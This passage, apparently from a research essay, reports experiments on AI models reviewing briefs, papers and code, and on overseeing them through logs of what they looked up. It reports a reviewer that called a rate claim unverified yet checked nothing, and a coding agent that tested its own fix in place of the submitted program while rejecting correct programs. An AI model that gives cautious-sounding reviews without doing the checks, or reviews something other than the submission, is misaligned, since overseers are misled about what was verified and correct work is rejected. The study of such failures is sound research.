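An explanation can't reveal an error if the reviewer never looked at the evidence for it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with a Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewer and short business briefs. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and each flawed brief had one wrong figure. The reviewer could check the companies' statements with a tool that showed one line at a time.

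Lijo first fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of 25 planted errors with no lookups, 8 with one, 12 with three and all 25 with nine. The first and last results are unsurprising, because the reviewer has almost nothing to go on without lookups, and nine lookups cover every figure. With one lookup, the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance, so reasoning about where to look was useful.

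Next, Lijo let the reviewer decide how much to check. Of these drafts, 30% had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it always checked something and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

A third version added an instruction to treat claims about the error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. Seven wrong figures got through. When the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error in all 20 cases.

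This result comes from one model on a task where a single lookup settles the answer, and checks are rarely that conclusive. But Zubeldia and colleagues found something similar in astrophysics papers. Their review system, Skepthical, must retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47% of citation errors. Claude Code, a coding agent given the same detailed instructions, could retrieve papers but never did, and it caught 27%. Claude Code did write scripts to check calculations, and it caught more numerical and mathematical errors than the same model without tools.

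Evidence helps less when the reviewer already has the information it needs. On machine learning papers, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, requiring retrieval gave no clear advantage. In the code experiment, showing reviewers the results of running the program on the requirement's examples reduced false rejections by only 1.5 points on audited labels. With adjudicated labels, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

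Letting a reviewer run code also doesn't ensure that it tests the submitted program. Farrag let a coding agent run programs while it reviewed them. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran commands, the agent replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it didn't test whether the original had the fault it described. It caught every bug but rejected 18% of correct programs.

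None of these experiments varied written explanations and checking separately, so they can't show that explanations are useless. Having to explain a verdict might help, for example, by making a model decide what to look up. An experimenter could test this by fixing the number of lookups and varying only whether the reviewer has to explain its verdict. Until then, supervisors of model reviewers should read the log of what a reviewer looked up as well as its reasons. In Lijo's experiment, a supervisor could have used the log to identify which reviews to distrust, even though many of the written reviews sounded suitably cautious.
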